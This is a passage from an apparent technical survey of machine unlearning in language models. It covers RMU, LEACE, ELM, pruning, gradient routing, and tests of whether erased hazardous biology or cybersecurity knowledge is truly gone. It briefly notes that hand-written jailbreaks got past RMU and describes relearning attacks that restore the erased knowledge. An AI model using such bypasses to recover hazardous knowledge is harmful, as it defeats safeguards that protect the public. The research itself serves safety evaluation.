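|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 68.1 | 52.4 | 65.0 | 58.1 |
| Zephyr-7B after RMU | 31.2 | 63.2 | 25.9 | 45.0 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 | 88.9 | 57.2 | 84.0 | 72.6 |
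| Yi-34B after RMU | 30.7 | 84.0 | 22.3 | 46.0 | 70.6 |

The overall MMLU score barely changes, but the score on introductory virology falls to chance in both models and the score on computer security drops substantially. The average doesn't show these losses, which is also a problem with TOFU's summary score. In a separate test on Zephyr-7B, Li and colleagues erased international and professional law, and the score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, dropped from 71.3 to 37.0. Erasing physics and economics did much less damage to related subjects.

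The choice of retain set probably contributed. The researchers had collected ordinary biology papers and ordinary code, but RMU worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, apparently because training on related text restored the knowledge being removed. They used Wikipedia articles instead, which gave RMU little information for distinguishing hazardous biology from ordinary virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the problem to the random target, which disturbs the whole activation regardless of which features carry the hazardous content, and proposes a more selective disturbance.

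RMU leaves most of the model's weights unchanged, and Li and colleagues concede that it may obfuscate knowledge more than remove it. To check for remaining knowledge, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. At every layer, the probes did only slightly better than chance. But when they erased cybersecurity knowledge from Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned the model on the forget set until the loss levelled off, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They ran this test on the earlier version of the method, but they draw the same conclusion about RMU. It suits companies that keep the weights private and can erase knowledge just before release, but it offers little protection once anyone can download and fine-tune the model. A later section compares how quickly fine-tuning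 undoes RMU and gradient routing.

### Linear concept erasure

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries and adds a constant. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula for editing activations so that every classifier of this kind fails. The method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), applies to any concept that sorts texts or tokens into classes, such as whether a text is in Spanish or whether a word is a noun. It works while the model runs and doesn't require training the model.

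The guarantee follows from their proof that linear classifiers gain nothing from the activations if and only if every class has the same average activation. Equal averages are enough because the average of a linear score over all Spanish texts equals the score of the average Spanish activation. So if Spanish and English share an average activation, every linear score has the same average in both languages. Under the usual training losses, which are convex, variation around that average can only make the predictions worse, so the best linear classifier ignores the activation.

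Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is +1 if the text is in the past tense and −1 if it is in the present tense. The second equals the first plus 1 if the text is in Spanish, and the first minus 1 if it is in English.

| Text | Before | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish, past | (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Spanish, present | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| English, past | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| English, present | (−1, −2) | (−1, −1) |

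Before the edit, a classifier can subtract the first entry from the second and get the language right every time. The Spanish average is (0, 1) and the English average is (0, −1). LEACE replaces the second entry with a copy of the first, which moves both averages to (0, 0). The tense is still there, but the language has gone. Setting the second entry to zero would also have made the averages equal, but at the cost of a mean squared change of 2, against 1 for LEACE. Among all edits that multiply the activation by a matrix and add a constant, LEACE makes the smallest change that satisfies the guarantee. The general formula is

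$$r(x) = x - W^{+}PW(x - \mu)$$

where μ is the average activation. *W* stretches and rotates the data so that every direction varies equally, *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and *W*⁺ undoes the stretching. LEACE subtracts the result from *x*. For a concept with two classes, it removes at most one direction.

In that example, the two languages are indistinguishable after erasure, but equal averages don't guarantee this. Suppose instead that the Spanish activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the English ones are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both averages are already (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. But the two entries have the same sign only in Spanish. An MLP layer could detect this with two neurons, one responding when the sum of the entries is positive and the other when it is negative. Their combined output is 2 for Spanish and 0 for English. The rest of the model can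 therefore use a concept that no linear classifier can detect. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that there is no tractable way to block every nonlinear classifier without destroying useful information, unless we know in detail how the data arose.

The guarantee is limited even for linear scores. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank texts usefully when its average is the same for both groups. If three of four Spanish texts score 1, the fourth scores −3 and four English texts all score 0, both languages average 0. But a randomly chosen Spanish text still outscores a randomly chosen English one 75% of the time, and a cut-off at 0.5 classifies seven of the eight texts correctly.

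LEACE also leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone who can run the model without the added step gets the concept back. It removes linearly readable information about a label, such as whether a text is Spanish, from the activations, but the model may still store all its Spanish vocabulary in its MLP layers.

A later layer can sometimes reconstruct the erased concept from other information, so Belrose and colleagues also applied LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edit for the first layer, passed the edited activations to the next layer, fitted the next edit there, and so on through the last layer. Fitting all the edits on the unmodified model might have failed, because each edit changes the input to later layers.

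Scrubbing part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from language models damaged them badly. For LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. For Pythia 6.9B, it rose from 0.64 to 3.57, worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token by its frequency alone. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on part of speech. If they are right, much of the damage comes from losing the concept and would occur however carefully a method removed it. An older method, SAL, did even more damage.

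Erasing gender from BERT, an earlier language model, reduced performance much less. After LEACE removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, the accuracy of a classifier that named each person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how well it recognised men's and women's professions dropped from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the classifier on the edited representations raised the gap back to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from them better than chance.

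### Erasure of Language Memory

RMU and LEACE make information in the activations harder to use, but neither specifies what the model should write instead. Gandikota and colleagues' method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), trains the model to predict text as if it lacked the knowledge. It gets the target from the original model, by asking how that model's predictions change when a prefix attributes the text to an expert in the subject or to a novice. For each next token *x*, the target probability is

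$$P_{\text{target}}(x) \propto P(x)\left(\frac{P(x \mid \text{novice})}{P(x \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta}$$

where *P*(*x*) is the original prediction with no prefix and η sets the strength of the erasure. The table works through an invented case with three possible tokens and η = 1.

| Next token | No prefix | Expert prefix | Novice prefix | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct technical term | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
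| Vague everyday word | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |

The technical term loses most of its probability because an expert is much more likely to use it than a novice. Where grammar calls for a comma, a comma is about equally likely after either prefix, so it stays likely, whereas under MaxEnt it would not.

ELM then trains the model to match the target on forget text and the original predictions on retain text. Smaller models need a further term, which trains them on passages sampled from the target distribution. Without this term, Zephyr-7B produced gibberish about the erased subject. The choice of target also matters, since Zephyr-7B still scored 57.9% on the WMDP biology questions when Gandikota and colleagues replaced the target with random predictions.

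Training keeps the original weights frozen and changes only adapters in the early layers. These adapters are low-rank, meaning each can alter a layer's output in only a few directions. For biology, the forget set contained 5,000 passages of at most 700 characters.

Gandikota and colleagues measured the scores below. Perplexity shows how unlikely the erased model's responses to WMDP questions are under another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, so lower is better.

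| Model | Erasure | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 64.4 | 44.3 | 58.5 | 6.0 |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 30.5 | 27.3 | 57.5 | 24.8 |
| Zephyr-7B | ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | None | 71.3 | 46.7 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | RMU | 46.2 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 3.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | ELM | 32.2 | 27.2 | 61.6 | 7.4 |
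| Qwen2.5-32B | None | 82.7 | 61.8 | 80.8 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ELM | 33.1 | 27.1 | 78.4 | 4.8 |

ELM and RMU erase about equally well on Zephyr-7B, the model for which RMU's inventors tuned their method. ELM looks far better on Llama 3, but there ELM's inventors were running a rival method that is sensitive to its settings. RMU also did badly in their Harry Potter test, where they acknowledge that a more thorough search for settings might be needed. They claim that models write more fluently about erased subjects after ELM than after RMU. This holds for Zephyr-7B but not for Llama 3, though the Llama 3 comparison isn't fair either, because RMU erased less from that model.

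ELM lowered MMLU scores by amounts ranging from about two points in Zephyr-7B to five in the base version of Llama 3 8B, and scores fell somewhat more in subjects close to the erased one. Models erased with ELM can also produce fluent text that makes no sense. When asked how two families of viruses differ, the erased Zephyr-7B wrote "Maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant" and then called the subject too dangerous to pursue.

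Linear probes found little of the erased knowledge at any layer. RMU disturbs the size of the activations throughout the model, but under ELM it returned to normal in the middle layers. That fits the aim of disrupting factual recall in the early layers while leaving the later layers able to write. These results don't show that the facts are gone, since the original weights are all still there underneath the adapters. All of the tests were in English, so they don't show whether the knowledge would appear in another language. The training target is only the original model's imitation of a novice, which may differ a good deal from a model that never read about the subject. Larger models seem to imitate a novice better, which may be why they don't need the fluency term.

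### Pruning neurons after training

A more direct approach is to find the neurons that a subject depends on and delete them. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024) calls this selective pruning. The developer runs the forget set and the retain set through the finished model and records how strongly each neuron responds. One simple importance score for neuron *i* is the ratio

$$s_i = \frac{\text{average strength on the forget set}}{\text{average strength on the retain set}}$$

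where strength is the size of the factor φ(*x* · *k*ᵢ) that scales the neuron's output vector. The developer then sets the parameters of the highest-scoring neurons to zero. The procedure needs no training, and nothing remains of the deleted neurons themselves.

Most of the relevant neurons may have unremarkable scores. Suppose the bilingual model has one neuron with an average strength of 2.0 on Spanish and 0.1 on English, and twenty neurons with 0.9 on Spanish and 1.0 on English. The first neuron scores 20 and is an obvious candidate for deletion, but it accounts for only a tenth of the total response to Spanish. The other twenty score 0.9 each. Deleting them would remove the rest of the response to Spanish, but also nearly all of these neurons' response to English. No score threshold removes the Spanish and keeps the English, because the two languages share neurons.

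Li and colleagues also tested Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), a method similar to pruning that they adapted from image classification. SSD finds individual parameters that matter more to the forget set than to the retain set and shrinks them instead of deleting them. After a search over 36 combinations of its two settings, SSD reduced Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions only from 63.7% to 50.2%, while its MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 40.7%. Chemistry was not an erasure target, but the score on the chemistry questions also fell, from 45.8% to 33.8%, whereas RMU left it unchanged. Parameters shared between the targeted knowledge and other knowledge would produce this pattern, but one method on one 2024-era model can't settle what pruning could achieve.

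*Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (Lo and colleagues, 2024) reports another weakness of pruning: a model can regain the concept with further training. In the example above, deleting the one obvious neuron leaves twenty that still respond to Spanish, and further training on Spanish text can build on them instead of starting from nothing. Cloud and colleagues' gradient routing avoids the search for neurons by controlling which parameters each kind of text updates during training.

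Later work has tried to find better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one recognisable thing. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* holds selected features at fixed values. One of its arguments against RMU is that nobody can tell from the altered weights what RMU has changed, whereas a developer can inspect a feature before suppressing it. But clamping, like LEACE, edits the activations while the model runs, so any knowledge in the weights stays there.

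## Testing whether knowledge was removed or suppressed

After any of these erasure methods, the model does badly on the forget set, but the developer needs further tests to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only suppressed. Each test tries to elicit the knowledge in a different way. If the model produces knowledge that the test could not have supplied, it must still have been storing it. If the test elicits nothing, the knowledge may be gone, or the test may have failed to reveal it.

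### Other wordings, other languages and optimised prompts

The easiest check is to ask the same question in different words. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describe how other researchers recovered supposedly erased information about Harry Potter from a model simply by changing the format of the questions. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) compared an existing set of test questions with a broader one of its own. Every erasure method scored worse at both forgetting and retaining on the broader set, because a model can suppress its answers to particular forms of a question and still keep the fact. Using the broader set for the erasure training as well improved both scores for every method except RMU. This result supports including several question formats in the forget and retain sets.

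Translating the questions works on the same principle. If a developer tried to erase a fact using English text and the model still gives that fact in French, the model still contains it.

A right answer is good evidence that a model still has the knowledge, if it couldn't have guessed, but a wrong answer is only weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Kaleem's experiment showed that this is true even when the question is reworded. *K-Bench* (2026) nevertheless says that methods that change the weights generally rely on the assumption that a model's answers to held-out questions are enough to show what it still knows. A failed jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's safeguards, is also weak evidence of removal. RMU withstood many automated jailbreaks, but people writing prompts by hand got past it.

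An evaluator can also have an algorithm search for a string of tokens that brings the erased answers back when placed in front of a question. Even if the answers return, the result is hard to interpret, because the string itself may carry information. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that a string of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can hold about 1,500 bits. Encoding the right answers to 55% of the WMDP biology questions, roughly the score that one such attack achieved, takes about 1,430. They then trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had overfitted, and optimised a string on that model. The same string raised the original model's accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8%. Nobody had erased anything from the original model, so the string can't have raised the score by undoing erasure. It may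 have carried answers or just made the model better at taking the test.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe tests for knowledge in the model's activations rather than its answers. If the probe does well on questions it wasn't trained on, the information is present in the model, even if the model doesn't use it.

A probe that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Li and colleagues' probes found little in an RMU model, but Deeb and Roger point out that jailbreaks can still extract knowledge from RMU models. A linear probe can detect only what the model computes as it processes the question, and the weights may hold much more. Probes are especially unreliable for RMU because it works by scrambling the activations they measure.

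### Fine-tuning on the forget set

A relearning test can measure how well a model performs after a fixed amount of training, or count the training steps it needs to reach a given level of performance. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) took the first approach. They fine-tuned every model on the same 512 sequences from the forget category, about half a million tokens, and recorded the lowest loss each reached on held-out text. Shilov and colleagues took the second, counting the steps until the forget loss matched that of a model from which nothing had been removed.

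Either result means little alone, because training on forget data also teaches the model that data. Deeb and Roger object that the number of training steps before knowledge returns doesn't show whether it was suppressed or learned again. Researchers can distinguish the two by giving the same training to a model that never saw the forget set, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean. If the erased model improves much faster, its knowledge was suppressed. If both improve at about the same rate, the erasure is as good as never having learned the material, at least against that amount and kind of training. Even a model that never saw the forget set will learn some of the subject if trained on enough of it, so no method can be expected to withstand unlimited fine-tuning.

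The learning rate can decide the outcome of a relearning test, so a model that relearns slowly at one setting has not passed. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retested several well-known erasure methods on WMDP's biology questions. Some of them made relearning take more steps, but only at small learning rates, and none prevented it once the evaluators tried a wide enough range. Deeb and Roger found something similar with RepNoise, a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After a more extensive search over settings, they reached the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the original model.

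Recovery also depends on the format of the fine-tuning data. Feng and colleagues erased biology knowledge from one model using multiple-choice questions and from another using full documents, then fine-tuned each on both formats. Recovery tended to take fewer examples when the format matched the one used for erasure, so an evaluator who tries only one format may overestimate how thorough the erasure was.

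### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed a test that can bring suppressed facts back without teaching them. They start from a strict definition of removal. Let θ be the trained model's weights, *U*(θ) the weights after erasure, and *Y* the correct answer to some question. The erasure has removed the answer if

$$I(U(\theta); Y) = 0$$

where *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the mutual information is zero, nobody could work out the year from the erased weights, however they examined them.

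Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the test estimates it. The evaluator randomly splits the erased facts into two sets, *T* and *V*, fine-tunes the erased model on *T*, and measures its accuracy on *V*. The facts must be independent, so that knowing those in *T* doesn't help anyone guess those in *V*. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 is no help in guessing that Pac-Man came out in 1980. If the erasure mostly taught the model a general habit of not producing facts from either set, training on *T* also weakens that habit for *V*. A rise in accuracy on *V* then shows that the model still stored some of those facts after the erasure.

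They ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, with four collections of facts. The model had learned three of them in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and 785 WMDP questions left after aggressive filtering for overlap. The fourth was random birth years for invented people, which they taught the model by fine-tuning before erasing them. *T* contained 628 questions and *V* 157. The erasure used plain sentences, while the retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions. For each of three erasure methods (gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers), they chose a strength that reduced accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5%.

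They summarise the result as a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the erased model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}$$

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method. This slightly overstates how much knowledge returned, because it includes the roughly 25% of questions that a model gets right by guessing. If the original model scores 70%, for example, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% then means an accuracy of about 62%, so about four-fifths of the accuracy above chance has returned.

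Stronger erasure didn't help much. When Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still restored much of the model's knowledge of the years.

With the birthdays, RMU's recovery rate was high again, but the rate for the other two methods was below 35%, so their accuracy on *V* must also have been below 35%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, which suggests that those two methods left little or nothing to recover. An early version of the paper reported that these facts came back too, but a reviewer's question exposed duplicate names in the data, and fixing them changed the result. This is only one dataset, but it suggests that a method may look more thorough on benchmarks such as TOFU than it would on knowledge from pretraining.

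The test is harder when a model hides facts separately for each person, with no general behavior to undo. Deeb and Roger built such a model by teaching it the birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen. They then trained it to forget some of them with the first half frozen, so the facts had to remain in the early layers. The retain set was other people's birthdays. Accuracy was 35% on the forgotten birthdays and 82% on the retained ones, and retraining on *T* raised accuracy on the forgotten ones back to 83%.

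A model can still pass this test without having lost the facts. If the erasure hid each fact in a different part of the network, uncovering the facts in *T* might not uncover the facts in *V*. The test also doesn't suit skills, because the parts of a skill are rarely independent. For example, someone who has studied half of Spanish will find the other half easier to learn.

Feng and colleagues challenge the assumption that *T* teaches nothing about *V*. They took Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, and fine-tuned it on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. Its accuracy on held-out questions rose significantly, although it had never seen those facts. The questions must share patterns that help a model choose the right option. Researchers can check for this by retraining a model that never learned the facts on *T* and measuring how much its accuracy on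 *V* rises. Deeb and Roger ran this control for the birthdays but couldn't for the other datasets, because every version of Llama 3 saw those facts in pretraining. For those datasets, the 88% figure depends on the chosen facts being independent.

### Fine-tuning on unrelated data

If a model regains knowledge after training on text that doesn't contain it, the knowledge was almost certainly still in the model. Feng and colleagues cite an example from Łucki and colleagues, in which RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Fine-tuning on just five examples from the retain set raised it back to 62.4%. Five examples can't teach the answers to more than a thousand questions, so RMU had left nearly all of the knowledge in place.

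This test also matters because people routinely fine-tune models and could accidentally restore erased knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) applied five common methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU, to a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model until it answered none of the forget questions correctly. Harmless retraining then restored the knowledge in most of the erased models. Retraining that included forget data raised accuracy above 60% in the worst case.

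Passing a test that fine-tunes the model on unrelated data is less informative, since fine-tuning on forget data is usually the harder test. The ranking of methods can also depend on which data is used. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that methods like NPO could withstand training on forget-like data better than methods that disturb the activations, but do worse after training on unrelated tasks such as arithmetic word problems. A developer who expects customers to fine-tune the model needs results from both tests.

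### Supplying the missing facts in the prompt

The evaluator can also put the erased facts in the prompt and see whether the model can use them. If it can, that doesn't mean the erasure failed, because a model that never learned the facts could do the same, as O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did. The test instead measures how much protection the removal provides. Shilov and colleagues expect models trained with gradient routing to be equally vulnerable to this, and regard removal as one of several layers of defence.

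A model that can't use the supplied facts may have lost the underlying capability, which gives more protection but may also make the model less useful. Or the erasure may have damaged its handling of anything that resembles the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes work showing that some methods turn words in the forget set into triggers, so the model gives a worse answer to a harmless question that contains one of them. Testing the model on harmless passages with the same vocabulary helps to distinguish the two explanations. If it can't make sense of those either, the failure is collateral damage.

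### Correcting the loss

Many of these tests compare losses, but a forget loss can be high for reasons that have little to do with what the model knows. Suppose a developer deletes part of the bilingual model, and at some point in a Spanish story three words could plausibly come next. The model gives them probabilities of 0.0000008, 0.0000001 and 0.0000001, and the first is correct. The loss is 14, which suggests total ignorance, but the model still ranks the correct word first and gives it eight times the probability of either alternative. If the scores of all three words rose equally until they shared nearly all the probability, the correct word would have a probability of 0.8 and a loss of 0.22.

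Logit calibration makes this kind of correction to the tokens' scores, or logits. After the removal, Shilov and colleagues added one adjustable number to the score of each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, left the rest of the model unchanged, and trained those numbers to minimise the forget loss plus 100 times the retain loss. The heavy weight on the retain loss stops the calibration from improving the Spanish at the expense of the English. Each number is the same wherever its token appears, so calibration can correct a token that has become too rare overall but can't teach the model when to use it. The researchers calibrated every model in the comparison, including the filtered ones.

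Average loss can be misleading even after calibration. If 95 tokens out of 100 have a loss of 2 and the other five have a loss of 42, the average is 4, the same as if every token had a loss of 4. But in the first case the model still predicts most of the text well. Shilov and colleagues therefore plotted each token's loss, which shows whether the whole distribution has moved or only a few extreme values.

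General damage also raises the forget loss, so the evaluator can use an undertrained model as a control. Shilov and colleagues took checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the 9,689-step training runs of their filtered models. They chose those from steps 8,500 and 8,000, whose loss on general knowledge matched that of the model they were testing. They then fine-tuned all the models on the forget set. Because the checkpoints matched the tested model's general loss at the start, a difference in general ability could not explain a difference in relearning between them.

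An early checkpoint of the original model can also help show how much of an erased model's apparent forgetting is general damage. Suppose the erased model has a retain loss of 2.1 and a forget loss of 2.6. If the original model had a forget loss of 2.5 when its retain loss was 2.1 during training, nearly all of the apparent forgetting is general damage. The match is never perfect, because an undertrained model hasn't yet learned some things, whereas a damaged one may need only a little training to recover what it had.

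The remaining difficulty is that equal differences in loss don't represent equal amounts of learning. Early in training the loss falls quickly, and later a small improvement takes a great deal of computation. The compute ratio of Roland and colleagues converts the loss into a share of the training run. They train a baseline model on all the data, with nothing removed, and fit a smooth curve to its loss on each subject. If *s*(ℓ) is the step at which the baseline's loss was ℓ, then

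$$\text{compute ratio} = \frac{s(\text{loss of the tested model})}{s(\text{final loss of the baseline})}$$

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its loss on virology is 2.00 × (step/10,000)^−0.1. Each loss below is then listed with the compute ratio of a model that has that loss.

| Baseline's training step | Loss on virology | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 2.14 | 0.5 |
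| 1,000 | 2.52 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 3.17 | 0.01 |

An erasure that raises the loss on virology text only slightly, from 2.00 to 2.14, leaves the model predicting virology only as well as the baseline did halfway through training. If the loss rises to 2.52, the model does only as well as the baseline did after a tenth of the run. The same conversion can show how much an erasure damages the retain set. If general text follows the same curve and its loss rises by 1%, to 2.02, the compute ratio falls to about 0.91, so this small increase is equivalent to losing almost a tenth of the training run.

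A model that never saw the forget set may have a ratio far from the ideal of zero, so the target is the ratio of a filtered model trained on the same data. When Roland and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories without those about deadlines, its ratio on deadline stories was 0.65, because the other stories had taught it most of what it needed. Shilov and colleagues use a similar measure but derive their curve from complete training runs of four model sizes, so the two papers' figures aren't interchangeable.

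The ratio also does not measure absolute ability, because it compares each model with a baseline of the same size. Roland and colleagues note that larger models remain better at the forgotten subjects even where their ratios are lower.

### What evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found

Most erasure methods continued to fail. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes the work of Łucki and colleagues as the most comprehensive adversarial evaluation, and reports their conclusion that erasure is no more robust than ordinary safety training and mostly obscures knowledge. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) retrained erased models on data similar to the forget set but distinct from it. Most methods had brought accuracy below 40%, near the 35% expected from guessing, but retraining raised it above 45% after one pass through the data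 and to about 50% after five. With the paper's own method, which projects the activations, accuracy stayed below 40%.

Newer methods can fail in the same way even if they score well beforehand. *BLADE* (2026) used a language model to judge forgetting on TOFU's 1% task, where lower scores are better. BLADE scored 0.01, while seven other methods scored between 0.6 and 1.8. But the paper also reports that BLADE performs worse when someone fine-tunes the erased model on the forget set for a single pass.

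The most promising results come from methods that avoid changing what many facts have in common. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) observe that a model can stop saying that the capital of France is Paris in many ways, including by forgetting what "capital" means. When they erased this fact in the usual way, the effect on "The capital of Spain is Madrid" was 84% as strong as the effect on the erased fact. Retraining on other facts repairs the shared parts, which brings the erased fact back. Before computing each update, CIR removes the most common patterns from the activations and gradients, leaving what is more specific to the fact. They combine it with a loss called MLP breaking, which makes the MLP outputs on the text to be forgotten as different as possible from the original outputs.

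Sondej and Yang tested CIR with Deeb and Roger's design on Llama 3.1 8B. In 50 erasure runs, what the model forgot before its retain loss had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten after retraining, but most of what it forgot after that point came back. They think this explains Deeb and Roger's result, since those experiments allowed much more damage. But stopping the older methods earlier wouldn't have made them work. When Sondej and Yang held them to the same 0.1% limit, none reduced accuracy by more than one percentage point.

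Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated the test and added a method of their own, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). They looked at the directions in which activations on the forget set vary most and found that erasure mainly changes these, and that retraining often reverses more than 90% of the change. Under a simplified linear model of training, they estimate the share of the change along one direction that *n* steps of retraining will reverse as

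$$1 - e^{-c\sigma^2 n}$$

where σ² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. By the time retraining has reversed 99% of the change along one direction, it has reversed less than 5% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. MCU therefore removes the high-variance directions from the activations before computing the erasure loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent on *V*, before and after retraining on *T*.

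| Method | Cybersecurity, erased | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, erased | Biology, retrained | Years, erased | Years, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 33.0 | 64.3 |
| MLP breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 | 27.0 | 51.5 |
| MLP breaking, CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 39.4 |
| MLP breaking, CIR, MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 | 25.9 | 30.9 |

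The original model scored 57.6% on cybersecurity, 64.0% on biology and 68.4% on the years. With CIR and MCU together, accuracy after retraining stayed fairly close to chance, and MMLU fell by no more than 1.3 points from 65.1. RMU reduced MMLU by 8 to 20 points, and the model still recovered most of the knowledge after retraining. Removing 32 random directions instead of the 32 most variable ones left cybersecurity accuracy at 37.6% after retraining, no better than CIR alone, so the choice of directions matters. MCU also reduced recovery on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B.

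These figures help answer Feng and colleagues' objection. If the model had learned the answers in *V* from the biology questions in *T*, accuracy should have risen substantially for every method. But with CIR and MCU it rose by less than four points, even though the model's general ability was intact. Most of the recovery after RMU must therefore have come from knowledge the model had kept.

They also suggest that whether an erasure is reversible depends more on what it changes than on how much general damage it does. On the years, RMU combined with CIR raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 10%, a hundred times Sondej and Yang's limit, yet accuracy after retraining was only 37.4%.

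Papers define "recovery" differently, so comparing such results across them requires care. Deeb and Roger divide one accuracy by another, while Xiao and colleagues and *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) subtract accuracy before retraining from accuracy after it. Subtraction favours methods that forget less initially. If one model goes from 20% to 40% and another from 35% to 40%, the second appears four times as robust, although both end at the same accuracy. It is fairer to compare accuracy after retraining with chance and with the original model's accuracy.

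The evidence for CIR and MCU comes from the people who developed them. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* defeated every method it tested by searching over learning rates, but it did not test CIR because no erased model was publicly available.

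## Routing updates to removable parameters during pretraining

Gradient routing confines what the model learns from the forget set during pretraining, so the developer doesn't have to undo it later. It has three main versions.

Cloud and colleagues introduced the method with a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). Shilov and colleagues moved the mask and changed how the model trains on retain data, calling their version Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). Roland and colleagues gave each of several topics its own removable module in Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM).

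### The routed derivative

A model computes its prediction from the input forwards. Training then works out the slopes from the loss backwards, which is known as backpropagation. An intermediate value *v*, such as a neuron's activation, affects the loss only through the values that the model computes directly from it, so its slope is a sum with one term for each of those values. Cloud and colleagues multiply every term by a weight α:

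$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

Here *u* runs over the values computed directly from *v*, and the tilde marks a slope that already includes the weights from later steps. Each training example can have its own set of weights, so Spanish text and English text can change different parameters. If every α is 1, the formula gives ordinary backpropagation.

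For example, suppose an activation feeds two later neurons, which contribute 0.3 and 0.2 to its slope, so the ordinary slope is 0.5. Setting α to 0 on the path through the neuron that contributes 0.3 leaves a slope of 0.2. Setting α to −1 there gives −0.1, so the parameters that produce the activation are updated in the opposite direction. ERA allows negative weights, which add some gradient ascent to the routing.

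The weights affect only the backward pass, so the forget parameters can use grammar and vocabulary stored elsewhere in the model and need to add only what the rest of the model lacks.

In code, the method takes one extra line per layer. If *a* is an activation and *m* its mask, the layer passes on

$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{sg}(a)$$

where sg is the stop-gradient operation, which keeps a value but treats it as a constant during backpropagation. The two parts always add up to *a*, so the prediction doesn't change. But the slope of *x* with respect to *a* is *m*, so a mask of 0 blocks the gradient and a mask of 1 lets it through.

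The same masking works on any part of a model. In one experiment with a 303-million-parameter model, Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients for all but one entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18 wherever the next token was "California". After training, they could make the model write about California by adding a number to that entry.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues tested ERA mainly on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the training data.

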